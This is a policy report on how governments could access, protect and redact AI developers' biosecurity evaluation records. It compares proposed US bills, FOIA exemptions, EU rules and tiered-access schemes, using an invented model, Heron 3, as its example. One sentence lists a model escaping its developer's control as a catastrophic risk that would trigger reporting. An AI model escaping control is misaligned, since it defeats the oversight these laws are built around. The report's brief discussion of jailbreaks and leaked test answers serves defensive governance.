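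An evaluator that found an "imminent enumerated risk" would have to tell Commerce within 72 hours of completing its assessment. Such a risk would involve a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control, with harm of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. Only Commerce could then act, by asking a federal judge in Washington to halt the model. Under the FRONTIER Act, by contrast, the Secretary could order the halt without going to court first.

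Developers would also have to test their models for serious risks, publish safety plans and model reports, and report major safety incidents to Commerce, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). A federal duty to test would be a real change, since California and New York leave the choice of tests to each developer's framework. But neither account mentions a duty to give officials full test records, even on request. On current information, this proposal is the closest of the three to a verifier that reports only serious findings.

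Anthropic has an interest in these rules because they would apply to it. CNA notes that the Trump administration banned the company from the Pentagon in February 2026 and in June forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks. A bill that required a judge's approval would have made the suspension harder to impose. Anthropic's interest doesn't make the idea wrong, and Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the draft "pretty reasonable", though he considers it weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

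### When an official would first see the protocol

None of the three proposals clearly requires developers to send the government all their biosecurity records in full. As written, the FRONTIER Act comes closest, because it lets officials demand the material behind a verifier's report on one of the largest developers. The American AI Security Act might give the government more, and sooner, if regulators interpreted "safety tests" broadly. Anthropic's draft, as reported, would leave the records with developers and evaluators.

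The invented model Heron 3 illustrates how much the timing varies between proposals. Suppose its January 2027 test had been about biology instead of baking, its developer was large enough to be covered by every proposal, and all the proposals were already in force. The developer ran the test from 11 to 14 January, made its decision on 22 January and plans to release the model on 15 March.

| Design | When an official first sees the test protocol | Compared with release |
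|---|---|---|
| Government testing before release | 22 January, if the developer submits the protocol and model as soon as it has made its decision | 52 days before |
| Inspection on request | 5 April, if an official reads the public report, asks on 22 March and gives the company 14 days | 21 days after |
| Routine submission every quarter | 30 April, if records are due 30 days after the quarter ends | 46 days after |
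| FRONTIER Act | 30 June, if the next six-monthly assessment arrives then and an official gets the supporting materials the same day | 107 days after |
| Verifier that reports only serious findings | Never, because the verifier found nothing serious | Never |

These dates depend on the assumptions. A routine submission rule could bring the date forward to 15 March by making records due at release, as the EU code's model reports are. If officials could instead inspect records on request, they might never ask. The FRONTIER Act allows the Under Secretary to order an extra assessment when a model's risks change significantly, so a worried official would not always have to wait until June.

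Earlier access could delay the release. A 30-day NSA review that began on 22 January would end on 21 February, well before the planned release. With the extension, it would end on 23 March, delaying the release by eight days. If the company waited until 1 March to submit the model, a full 60-day review would delay the release until 30 April.

A serious finding would change the timetable. If a verifier decided on 1 March that Heron 3 posed an imminent catastrophic risk, Commerce would receive a referral by 4 March, 11 days before release. But the FRONTIER Act does not list what the referral must contain, so officials might receive only a description of the danger and have to ask separately for the protocol.

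Even 22 January is too late for officials to improve the original test. A law could give them time by requiring developers to file the protocol before the first run, here by 11 January, and to keep the transcripts available on request. The protocol would be much shorter than the transcripts, so officials would get the most useful part of the record early without having to read millions of answers. None of the three proposals appears to contain such a rule.

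### Which office should receive the record

CAISI, which the government had renamed by October, has the strongest case based on experience because it already tests developers' models and can do so in classified settings. Its legal position is weaker. FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* noted in June 2026 that Congress had never formally authorised the centre. The draft act, a broader predecessor of the FRONTIER Act, would have authorised both the centre and funding of $100 million a year for three years.

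That draft would have given oversight to CAISI, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). The FRONTIER Act as introduced gives it to the new Under Secretary. Separating the regulator from a centre that relies on companies' voluntary cooperation might help both, but the Under Secretary would still need to use the centre's technical staff or hire people with similar skills.

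Both offices are in the Commerce Department, which also promotes American business and decides which companies may export AI chips. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that House Democrats have opened an investigation into whether Nvidia holdings associated with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's family influenced his decisions. The investigation had reached no conclusion when the roundup was written, and a Commerce spokesman said the department had followed proper procedure in the smuggling case at issue. The dispute shows why a company might worry if a Secretary with financial ties to a rival could read its test records and suspend its models.

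Lawmakers have considered other offices within Commerce. *To establish the Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office*, a U.S. Senate bill from the previous Congress, would have created an office specifically for this work. A July 2026 draft from Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, would set up an AI risk board inside NIST (U.S. Senate, 2026). The draft defines a frontier model partly by whether it performs well at tasks that pose a serious risk to national security or public health. Unlike a threshold based on computing power, that wording might cover a small but dangerous biological model.

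The NSA has secure buildings, cleared staff and long experience of keeping secrets. Its main expertise is communications intelligence and cybersecurity, so it would need to borrow biologists to judge an uplift trial. Its secrecy would also make mistakes harder for outsiders to find. Independence is a concern here too, because the NSA is part of the Defense Department. If Anthropic had to submit its models to the NSA, the reviewers would belong to a department that had banned the company earlier the same year.

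Health agencies have the opposite strengths. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention helps run the federal programme that inspects laboratories holding dangerous pathogens, and the Food and Drug Administration regularly reviews companies' confidential trial data. Their staff could tell whether a model's advice would work. But they have much less experience testing general-purpose AI models for misuse, and none of the three proposals makes a health agency the main recipient.

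In February 2026, Obernolte said that CAISI should create a "regulatory toolbox" for other agencies to use in their own fields, according to MeriTalk's *Obernolte*. His example was medical devices, but the same approach could let CAISI run the software while government biologists assess the answers.

Changes in the White House affect state offices less than federal ones, and some state offices already receive summaries of the risks from developers' internal use of their models. But California's emergency services office and New York's financial regulator probably have few staff who can assess virology tests and no secure facilities designed for such material. The FRONTIER Act would also let state attorneys general sign up for verifiers' reports. It is unclear whether those copies would be redacted. If not, up to 50 more offices could hold sensitive details.

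A civilian technical office with its own statute looks like the best main recipient. It could bring in biologists from health agencies and use the NSA's facilities for the few tests that depend on secret intelligence. Congress would still have to protect the office from political pressure, perhaps by giving its director a fixed term.

### The dispute over state laws

Preemption means that a federal law overrides state law. Congress can set a minimum standard, or floor, and let states require more. It can also set a ceiling that stops states from adding duties.

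The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, would bar states from adopting or enforcing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: outside audits, incident reporting and disclosure about catastrophic risk. The disclosure category specifically includes the results, methods, benchmarks and thresholds of safety tests. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315 as the main targets.

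The bill's wording leaves states at least two possible ways to regulate biosecurity records. A state could argue that a duty only to keep test records involves no disclosure, audit or incident report. New York might then be able to restore its old retention rule, as long as companies didn't have to show the records to anyone. A state might also be able to regulate specialised biological models, because the bill defines catastrophic risk in terms of frontier models. Developers would surely challenge both readings, since the clause refers more broadly to "an AI model".

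Supporters of preemption say that companies selling products nationwide should not have to follow 50 sets of rules. Obernolte says the federal government should define which matters belong to Congress and which to the states. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that about $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, and that the estimate rests on the group's own assumptions. The estimate also covers state AI laws in general, so it is of almost no use for estimating the cost of keeping biosecurity tests.

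Opponents reply that states have acted while Congress has not. Butler (2025) argues in *The Preemption Fight Goes Far Beyond AI. States Must Persist* that there is no evidence that AI companies cannot comply with existing state laws. When the June 2026 draft proposed a three-year limit on state rules, Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation said it would turn the floor for state legislation into "a federal ceiling", according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three year preemption of state laws* (2026). A group of 203 state lawmakers from 42 states also opposed the limit.

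The federal government can influence state laws without a preemption statute. In February 2026 the White House told Utah's Senate majority leader that a Republican AI safety bill was "unfixable". The bill would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents to a state office. It had passed a House committee without dissent but then died in the state Senate, as Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) recounts.

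Anthropic wrote in June that states should keep full authority "absent a strong federal law", but its October draft would override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. These positions are consistent only if the draft counts as a strong law. That is doubtful for test records, because the EU already requires detailed documentation that officials can request, and the reported draft has no equivalent.

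Trahan has since moved towards making the federal law a minimum standard. On 19 November 2026 she released a new summary of the FRONTIER Act under which more protective state laws would remain in force, although she had not released the full text by the end of the month. With that change, New York could bring back its rule on replicable test records and require developers to show those records to officials. Companies would still face different rules in different states, which the industry wants to avoid.

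### Where the bills stand

Congress had not passed any of these proposals by early December 2026. The FRONTIER Act went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science, Space and Technology Committee on 23 July, the day it was introduced (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in September that Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November. By mid-November, the bill had 11 co-sponsors from both parties (Crowell & Moring, *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026).

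The bill may lose that support because of the changes to it. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that Obernolte had not agreed to the new version and that Trahan might go ahead without him. The American AI Security Act is with the House Energy and Commerce and Intelligence committees, and no member of Congress appears to have introduced Anthropic's draft.

Any bill that hasn't passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced. Democrats will control both chambers of the next Congress, but they will have 56 Senate seats, and most legislation there needs 60 votes to overcome a filibuster. President Trump could also veto a bill, so a federal duty to disclose biosecurity records will probably need Republican support.

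## Protecting trade secrets and personal data

A full test record contains business secrets and personal information as well as evidence about risk, so a law that gives officials the record must also control who else can see it. Freedom-of-information laws and AI laws already contain many of the necessary rules, but legislators wrote few of them with complete test records in mind.

### What is secret and what is personal

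The New York State Senate text of the original RAISE Act defined a trade secret as information that has economic value because other people do not know it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. California's SB 53 and New York's amended Act use the term without defining it.

Elicitation methods best fit the definition of a trade secret. A prompt that raises a model's score on a biology test may also improve a product the company sells. Test records can also reveal an unreleased model's size, design or launch date. Private benchmarks are valuable too, and they often belong to outside evaluators such as SecureBio, so a developer's disclosure may include another organization's trade secrets.

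It is harder to decide whether a model's known weaknesses are trade secrets. If a particular jailbreak works on a model, a rival could use that information to win customers, and an attacker could use it to misuse the model. A disappointing test score has a weaker claim to protection. The developer could argue that rivals would benefit from knowing the score, but by that standard almost any bad safety result would be a trade secret.

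Some reports to regulators contain secrets that competitors would probably value more than the biosecurity tests or their results. Companies that sign the EU's voluntary code must use model reports to tell the AI Office about developments that materially change the risks. The examples in *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) include new ways of improving a model's capabilities and the features of unusually efficient designs.

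The personal information concerns three groups. Records of uplift trials include participants' recruitment forms, screen recordings and performance results. Expert testers may not want strangers to know that they understand dangerous pathogens, and replacing their names with codes may not hide their identities in a small field. If a developer tests its safeguards on real conversations, the records can also include users' medical or family details.

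Officials rarely need the names of trial participants, so a developer can identify them by code in the records it discloses. It can store the list that links codes to names separately, and let a reviewer check a few entries to confirm that the participants existed. Before the trial, the developer should also tell participants that a government may read their data and how long the developer will keep it.

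### How a record can travel

Anyone, including a journalist or a competitor, can ask a public agency for its documents. A developer can also lose control of a record in a lawsuit, where the other side can demand relevant files and a court can order the developer to produce them. The lawsuit risk comes mainly from retention, because it exists even if no official has ever seen the record.

The exemptions in the federal Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) do not authorize agencies to withhold information from Congress. A committee might keep a test record confidential, but the Constitution protects members from lawsuits if they disclose it in debate. In 1971 Senator Mike Gravel read parts of the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, into the public record at a subcommittee meeting.

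Agencies also share documents with one another. The EU's AI Office may request model documentation on behalf of national authorities that strictly need it for their supervisory work, according to the European Union's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* (2025). Each transfer creates another copy, which may fall under a different country's or state's records law.

Records disclosed to the government could also be stolen. In January 2024 an intruder got into an online system that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency used to collect security information from chemical plants. The agency found no evidence that the intruder had copied anything, but warned that plants' vulnerability assessments, security plans and staff details might have been exposed. An office with less cybersecurity expertise could hardly promise better protection.

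### The Freedom of Information Act and *Argus Leader*

FOIA lets anyone request records from a federal agency, which must release them unless one of nine exemptions applies. Exemption 4 covers trade secrets. It also covers commercial or financial information that an agency got from a person, if the information is privileged or confidential.

The Supreme Court interpreted the word "confidential" in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019). A South Dakota newspaper had asked the Agriculture Department how much each shop took in food-stamp payments. Since 1974, many courts had allowed agencies to withhold such information only if its release would probably cause substantial competitive harm. The Court rejected that test by six votes to three. It held that information is confidential at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and gives it to the government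 under an assurance of privacy, but did not decide whether the assurance is essential.

Much of a biosecurity test record would probably qualify as confidential commercial information. In 1983, the federal appeals court in Washington held that manufacturers' safety data on artificial eye lenses were commercial because the companies needed the data to get approval to sell the lenses. An AI developer has a similar interest in tests that affect a model's release. It could claim confidentiality for the prompts and transcripts behind a score, but not for a score it had already published in its system card.

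Under Justice Department guidance issued after the decision, information generally loses this protection if the agency told the company in advance that it would publish the information. A disclosure law could therefore promise to keep elicitation methods private and announce that average scores will be public.

Exemption 4 still leaves developers with some uncertainty. Under a 2016 amendment, an agency can usually withhold information only if it can foresee harm from releasing it, and courts have disagreed about what this requires for business information. The agency must also release any part of a document that it can reasonably separate from the secret parts. A company can sue to stop a release, and the federal Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for officials to disclose business secrets without legal authority.

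Exemption 3 offers firmer protection. It applies when another federal statute requires an agency to withhold the information, or describes the particular types of information to withhold. A statute passed after October 2009 must cite the exemption expressly. Congress could therefore exempt the questions, transcripts and elicitation methods submitted under a new AI law, and the 2016 harm test would not apply to them. Listing the protected items would be safer than exempting everything a developer submits, which would also keep the scores from the public, however alarming they were.

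Agencies can withhold names and personal details under Exemption 6, which covers personnel, medical and similar files whose release would be a clearly unwarranted invasion of privacy.

FOIA covers only agency records. In *Forsham v. Harris* (1980), the Supreme Court ruled that the raw data from a federally funded diabetes study were not agency records. The researchers held the data, and the government had never exercised its right to obtain them. If a law let officials inspect test files on a developer's premises, the files would probably stay outside FOIA until an official took a copy. The official's own notes would be agency records.

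### The clauses in California, New York and the EU

*California SB 53* (2025) exempts three kinds of document from California's Public Records Act: reports of critical safety incidents, assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, and reports from whistleblowers. The exemption does not mention full test records, which the law never requires companies to submit. If the attorney general obtained such a record in an investigation, the state would have to rely on its general exceptions for trade secrets and investigative files to withhold it.

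A California law that required full records would therefore need a broader exemption. The state constitution requires legislators to justify such an exemption by adopting findings that identify the interest it protects and show why that interest needs protection, as CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025) explains.

New York's amended Act has similar exemptions but gives officials more freedom to share. California limits access to summaries of internal-use risk to staff with "a specific need to know". Its officials may pass incident and whistleblower reports to other parts of government, but must first "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets and security. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828* also lets the state's AI office pass the summaries to any government body it chooses, and the office "may consider" the same risks but doesn't have to.

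New York exempts the copies it shares from its own freedom-of-information law, but it cannot exempt a copy held by a federal agency. FOIA applies to that copy, and a state statute does not qualify under Exemption 3. A summary that is confidential under New York law might therefore depend on Exemption 4 for protection once a federal agency holds it.

The New York exemption also seems to contain a drafting error. It covers internal-use reports made under section 1421, but the duty to send them is in section 1422. A court would probably read the exemption as the legislature intended, but a requester could argue that it does not cover these reports. A one-line amendment would fix the error.

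Article 78 of the EU AI Act requires everyone who applies the Act to protect trade secrets, including source code, along with security interests and the integrity of investigations. Authorities may request only data they strictly need. They must secure what they receive and delete it once they no longer need it. Deletion reduces what a breach could expose, but it may leave the developer with the only copy, which makes the developer's retention duty more important.

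Under a 2001 regulation on public access to documents, EU institutions may withhold documents to protect commercial interests unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure.

More detailed rules for investigations took effect on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. They cover cases where the Commission relies on one developer's documents to accuse another, which has a right to see the evidence. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the accused company receives versions without the business secrets. Only a limited number of named outside lawyers, economists and technical experts may see the full documents, and they may not show them to their client. In exceptional cases, the Commission can withhold a document even from these outside advisers.

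### Redaction with reasons

A redacted document is much more useful when readers know what is missing. Under the California and New York rules described earlier, developers describe what they redacted, give their reasons, and keep the original. Signatories to the EU code instead give the AI Office unredacted model reports, except where national security law requires redactions. If a public version is necessary, they publish a summary that leaves out sensitive commercial information.

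The invented baking test from earlier shows how one paragraph could appear in three versions.

| Version | Text |
|---|---|
| Full, kept by the developer | Heron 3 averaged 57.2% on BakeFix 2.1, and professional bakers averaged 60%. In one run with web search on by mistake, it scored 66.0%. Our prompt, which makes the model list what each ingredient does before answering, added about four points. The model never found the cause of the sunken sponge in question 114. Ana Ruiz, a pastry chef who checked the grading, thinks our answer key is wrong there. Heron 4 will use the same prompt when it launches in September. |
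| Government | Heron 3 averaged 57.2% on BakeFix 2.1, and professional bakers averaged 60%. In one run with web search on by mistake, it scored 66.0%. Our prompt, which makes the model list what each ingredient does before answering, added about four points. The model never found the cause of the sunken sponge in question 114. Grader 2 thinks our answer key is wrong there. (Removed: launch plans for another product. Reason: trade secret that does not affect this result.) |
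| Public | Heron 3 averaged 57.2% on BakeFix 2.1, and professional bakers averaged 60%. In one run with web search on by mistake, it scored 66.0%. (Removed: a prompting method that added about four points. Reason: trade secret.) The model failed one question in every run. (Removed: the question. Reason: trade secret, because the test is private.) One grader disputes the answer key for that question. (Removed: launch plans for another product. Reason: trade secret that does not affect this result.) |

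The public version omits the prompt and the question but still shows how much the prompt mattered. The state laws do not clearly require developers to disclose the size of that effect. A developer could write only "prompting method removed, trade secret", and readers would not know whether the method had added four points or forty.

The developer could also misuse the process by removing the sentence about web search and calling it a trade secret. Public readers could not challenge that claim, but an official with the government version would see that the sentence contained a number the company disliked and no secret method. Redaction with reasons therefore works best when somebody outside the company can compare the two versions. Neither California nor New York gives officials a routine right to see the original.

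The state rules cover personal data less clearly than trade secrets. New York's original Act listed employee and customer privacy as a reason for redaction. The amended Act dropped it, so a developer would need another ground for redacting personal data, such as a privacy law that forbids the disclosure. The change may matter little, because the public summaries do not have to name anyone.

### The rule for chemical safety studies

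American chemical law limits secrecy more firmly. Section 14 of the Toxic Substances Control Act generally requires the EPA to protect companies' confidential information, but does not stop it from disclosing a health and safety study of a chemical that is already on sale or for which the law requires testing or advance notice. The Act counts the underlying information as part of the study. The agency must still protect details that would reveal how a company makes the chemical or the proportions of a mixture.

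In 2005, the Government Accountability Office reported that companies claimed some information as confidential in about 95% of their notices for new chemicals. This suggests that companies will routinely claim secrecy when doing so takes little effort, though it doesn't prove that the claims were false. Congress tightened the rules in 2016. Companies must now justify many secrecy claims when they make them, and the EPA reviews a sample. Many claims expire after ten years unless the company renews them.

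The public has a stronger claim to know what a product can do to people than how a company makes it, and this principle applies well to AI. By that reasoning, a developer should not be able to hide a model's score, the expert baseline, the rule for refusals or the threshold merely because disclosing them is commercially awkward, but it could keep its training methods secret.

There are reasons both to disclose elicitation methods and to protect them. Nobody can interpret a test result without knowing the method, just as nobody can interpret a toxicology study without knowing the dose. But these methods are also part of how a company gets the best performance from its product. A fair compromise would be to give officials the exact method and to give the public a general description of it, along with how much it changed the score.

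The comparison does not hold for test questions and transcripts. A solvent's toxicity doesn't change when a study of it is published, and another laboratory can repeat the work. But publishing a private benchmark can make it useless for testing any later model. Some biological answers would also be dangerous to publish, regardless of who owned them. A rule requiring disclosure of the whole study and its underlying data would therefore go too far for AI.

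Ten years also seems too long for most AI secrecy claims. A chemical can stay on the market for decades, while a prompting trick may be common knowledge within two years. A term of two or three years would suit the industry better, with renewal if the company could show that the information was still valuable.

### Fear of leaks and fear of secrecy

Developers' worries are clearest in Europe, where a regulator has the power to inspect their models. In April, CCIA Europe (2026), a trade association for technology companies, objected to the European Commission's draft rules for investigations. It warned that one outside expert could evaluate several competing developers and leak one company's secrets to another. It also complained that the draft required the Commission only to "take into account" whether an expert had security procedures, and gave companies no formal way to object to an expert.

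The final rules met some of these objections. A developer may now submit reasoned concerns about an expert's independence or skills, and the Commission may dismiss an expert who fails to protect secrets. Experts, too, must collect only necessary data, secure it and delete it. When judging independence, the Commission must consider an expert's contracts with any developer over at least the previous 12 months. The same expert can still evaluate two rivals, though banning this completely might leave too few qualified people in a field as small as biosecurity testing.

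The Commission may require a developer to switch off logs that track what its evaluators do, as far as necessary to protect the evaluation. CCIA Europe objects that companies need those logs for security. The Commission's motive is reasonable, because a developer that could watch a secret test might learn its questions, but a leak would be harder to trace without logs. An independent party could keep the logs sealed until someone alleged a breach.

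Gauci (2025), in *Secrecy Without Oversight*, argues that companies can obstruct regulators under Article 78 simply by asserting that information is confidential. He proposes giving companies 30 days to justify a claim. If they failed, the regulator would automatically receive the material in a secure setting. He relies partly on a February 2025 ruling in which the EU's Court of Justice held that an Austrian credit-scoring company could not use trade secrets as a blanket reason to refuse to explain its automated decisions. An authority or court had to weigh the competing interests.

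Gauci is right to distinguish publishing a secret from showing it to a regulator, but his reading of Article 78 seems too pessimistic for general-purpose models. Article 53 expressly includes trade secrets among the documents that officials can obtain, and the Commission can fine a developer that refuses a valid request. The credit-scoring case concerned data-protection law, so it supports his argument only by analogy. He wrote a year before the Commission's enforcement powers began, and he gives no example of an AI developer blocking a request this way.

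His worry is more justified for the public versions, because a developer that makes a broad secrecy claim there may face no challenge for years. Officials' access to the original would help. So would a short list of facts that no company may redact for commercial reasons, such as scores, baselines and the number of abandoned runs. Companies would lose little, because the list would contain no prompts, questions or training methods.

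Having reviewers inspect files on the developer's premises, or on a terminal that prevents copying, limits both theft and public-records requests. Naming the reviewers and making them wait before working for a competitor would reduce the risk that rivals benefit. None of these measures protects a developer from a lawsuit over its own files. A judge can restrict who reads the files during the case, but a confidentiality clause that kept them from injured people would give companies a reason to label everything secret.

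## Handling details that could help someone cause harm

Some parts of a biosecurity test record could help someone cause harm, even if they have no commercial value. A trade secret leak mainly hurts the owner, who was free to disclose the secret anyway, but releasing a dangerous method puts other people at risk even if the developer consents. A disclosure law therefore needs separate rules for this material, and they should bind even a developer that is willing to publish everything.

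### What an attacker could learn

Test-writers tend to ask about the steps where beginners fail, so a list of questions may show an attacker which steps matter most. The answer key, or a model's correct answers, may supply the knowledge that beginners lack. Results from safeguard tests show which requests got past the model's protections.

*Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) introduced the term "information hazard" for a risk that arises when true information that could cause harm, or help someone cause it, spreads or might spread. A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An idea hazard comes from a general idea that a skilled person could develop without further help. An attention hazard comes from drawing attention to something already public, which can help an attacker choose among many options.

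A test record can contain all of these. Transcripts with correct answers are mostly a data hazard, while a detailed attack scenario is an idea hazard. Even a table of scores by topic could help an attacker. If a model scored 90% on one stage of a task and 20% on the others, the attacker would learn which stage to ask it about. OpenAI gave a similar reason for withholding its experts' specific findings on GPT-6.2 Astra.

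People disagree most about attention hazards, because the facts are already public. In at least one real case, American worry about bioterrorism prompted al-Qaeda to start its own biological programme, according to *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018). *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity* (Atanda, Nicotra and colleagues, 2025) recounts that the programme drew on published scientific papers but never achieved the large-scale release it sought.

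The 2018 essay *Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards* leaves out citations even to hazards that anyone can look up, on the grounds that every link makes them a little easier to find. If developers applied that rule to model reports, they could hardly name the subject of a test, and readers could not tell whether the test was relevant. Bostrom warns that clumsy secrecy can backfire. *Spycatcher*, a rather dull memoir by a former British intelligence officer, became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher's government tried to ban it. Developers should routinely withhold whole sets of questions, because blacking out three questions in a published list of 300 would show everyone which three to worry about.

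Lewis and colleagues suggest that information is more dangerous if it adds a lot to what is already available, or if it supplies the hardest missing piece of a plan. The danger also depends on who the likely attackers are. Publishing an easy step changes little if they are few and highly skilled, because they could probably work it out themselves, but the same step might stop a large number of unskilled attackers. OpenAI's High threshold is closer to addressing the second case, so reviewers of those tests should not dismiss an answer as harmless because any specialist would know it.

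### Questions that stop working once published

Harmless questions may also need to be kept secret, because a published test can end up in later models' training data. This problem is called benchmark contamination. Suppose a model can answer half of a 300-question test unaided, but has memorised the answers to 60 of the questions from the internet. It will get those 60 right and about 120 of the other 240, so its score will rise from 50% to about 60% although its ability has not changed. That would be enough to reach the threshold for the invented model Heron 3.

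Contamination makes a model look more dangerous than it is on a capability test and safer than it is on a safeguard test. A model that has learned to refuse 200 known prompts, for example, may still answer others. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Response to AISI's RFI on Safety Considerations* (2024) raises the related worry that full publication would help people deliberately circumvent the tests.

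This problem is easier to manage than an information hazard. Test-writers can replace the questions, and once they retire a test, they can publish the harmless ones. Publishing a single example before then has little downside, and Reed and colleagues argue that it keeps many of the benefits of a private test. But a dangerous answer may become more dangerous over time if the equipment needed to use it gets cheaper.

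### The cost of withholding too much

In 2013 researchers reported a new type of botulinum toxin that existing antitoxins apparently could not neutralise. They withheld its genetic sequence, and the journal agreed because there seemed to be no treatment. As a result, few other groups could work on a treatment or check the claim. When other laboratories eventually received samples of the bacterium, they found that an existing antitoxin did work. Lewis and colleagues conclude that too much caution can make a risk harder to assess.

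Something similar could happen with an AI test. Suppose one of SecureBio's requests for help getting past DNA suppliers' checks led a model to find a real gap. The suppliers would be best placed to close it, but a rule that let only officials see the finding would keep it from them.

A disclosure law should therefore give the receiving office a way to pass on specific warnings. The industry's own guidance, Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), also calls for giving the right people timely notice of actionable information. The warning need not include the transcript, because a supplier could fix a gap after learning what kind of order got through, without seeing the model's explanation.

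### The H5N1 papers

The best-known attempt to redact dangerous biology failed, partly because no such channel existed. In 2011 two teams altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, the usual stand-in for people in flu research. The natural virus had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it, but it did not spread easily between humans. Ron Fouchier's team in the Netherlands sent its paper to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka, who worked in Wisconsin and Tokyo, sent his to *Nature*.

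US officials asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) to review both papers. The board had no legal power to stop publication, as *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* explains. In December 2011 it unanimously recommended that the journals publish the papers without the key information needed to repeat the experiments, according to *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*. Authorised researchers were to receive the full details separately.

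The plan lasted about three months. In February 2012 a World Health Organization meeting ended with a call for full publication. The authors revised their papers, and the board met again on 29 and 30 March. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) records a unanimous vote to publish Kawaoka's paper in full and a 12-to-6 vote to release Fouchier's, for which the board wanted some clarifications. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

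Officially, the board reversed its position because of new evidence, including clearer manuscripts, unpublished data on the disease and security information, according to the Center for Vaccine Ethics and Policy's *NIH Statement* (2012). Members now thought the work was less dangerous than it had first seemed. But board member Ken Berns, a geneticist, said in *One Study, Two Paths* that the board had also found it "couldn't make redaction work". There was no good international system for getting the details to the people who needed them, and no agency would take on the job. Berns was one member of a large board, but his account fits the WHO's objections.

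Redaction should be easier for AI test records than it was for the flu research. Many people had a good reason to see the details of the flu mutations, because health agencies in many countries wanted to watch for them in wild birds. Few people need the transcripts of a model's biosecurity test, and a law can name most of them in advance.

Redaction also had limits in this episode. Fouchier had described his result at a conference in Malta in September 2011, before the board gave its advice. Removing the methods could not hide that the experiment had worked, which Bostrom would count as useful information in itself. The board also changed its mind about the danger after seeing fuller papers, which suggests that reviewers who see only a redacted version may overestimate a risk as well as miss one.

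### Deciding before the test

Developers can avoid some of these problems by deciding how to handle sensitive results before they have any. Atanda and colleagues at RAND designed a process for this. Researchers fill in a short form before a project starts, a longer one within eight weeks of the start, and both again at the end. They rate the likelihood and the consequences of misuse on five-point scales, and the combined rating determines whether they publish freely, hold back methods or data, or in rare cases stop. An independent review group checks their judgement when necessary.

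The first form usually takes less than half an hour and the second about an hour, so a developer with ten benchmarks would spend only a few working days on them, even with repeats. RAND designed the process for its own research, and it has not been peer reviewed. It also relies heavily on researchers to report the hazards of their own work honestly, and a developer with a product to launch has more reason than a think tank to say there are none.

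The test design can also keep dangerous material out of the record. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security recommends testing specialised biological models on harmless substitutes wherever possible, such as by asking whether a model can improve a benign microbe. It warns that such a model, unlike a chatbot that repeats published facts, could produce a new harmful design during a test. However, substitutes give weaker evidence, and a developer could dispute a bad result by arguing that the harmless task was easier than the dangerous one.

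### Three tiers of access

The 2025 and 2026 guidance mostly favours giving different audiences different levels of detail, rather than publishing everything or keeping it all secret. The most specific proposal is *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI Bio Safety Evaluations* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of AI developers. It proposes publishing the research question, general method, main findings and limitations. Detailed methods and full threat scenarios would go only to trusted networks, which include government agencies, selected researchers and other developers. Specific weaknesses, training data and private test sets would stay with the few organisations that need them to make decisions. *A national framework for managing dual-use research of concern*, which covers biological research in general, similarly recommends tiered access to high-risk data and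 a log of who has viewed which data.

The forum's guidance is voluntary, and under it officials would see the most sensitive material only "when appropriate". A disclosure law would instead give them a right to see it. The law could set three tiers: a public summary, a controlled copy that the government holds, and material that officials may read only in a secure room. The table shows a possible tier for each part of the record.

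| Part of the record | Tier | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose, number and format of questions, scores, baselines, thresholds, refusal rule, number of runs | Public | Readers need these to interpret the result, and they teach no method |
| One example question | Public, with dangerous details removed | It shows how hard the test is |
| Type of attacker and general kind of threat | Public | Readers can judge whether the test is relevant |
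| Full threat scenario | Government copy, or secure room if the threat is very severe | It could serve as the outline of a plan |
| Exact prompts, tools, grading code and log of runs | Government copy | Reviewers need them to check the score, but some could help people get more dangerous work out of a model |
| Scores by topic | Government copy | They show which stages the model is best at |
| Decision memos and dissents | Government copy, with dangerous passages moved to the secure room | Reviewers need the reasoning more than the technical detail |
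| Harmless questions, answers and transcripts | Government copy | Publication would contaminate the test |
| Dangerous questions, correct answers and the matching transcripts | Secure room | They may supply a missing step |
| Working jailbreaks and other unfixed weaknesses | Secure room until fixed | Anyone who had them could use them at once |

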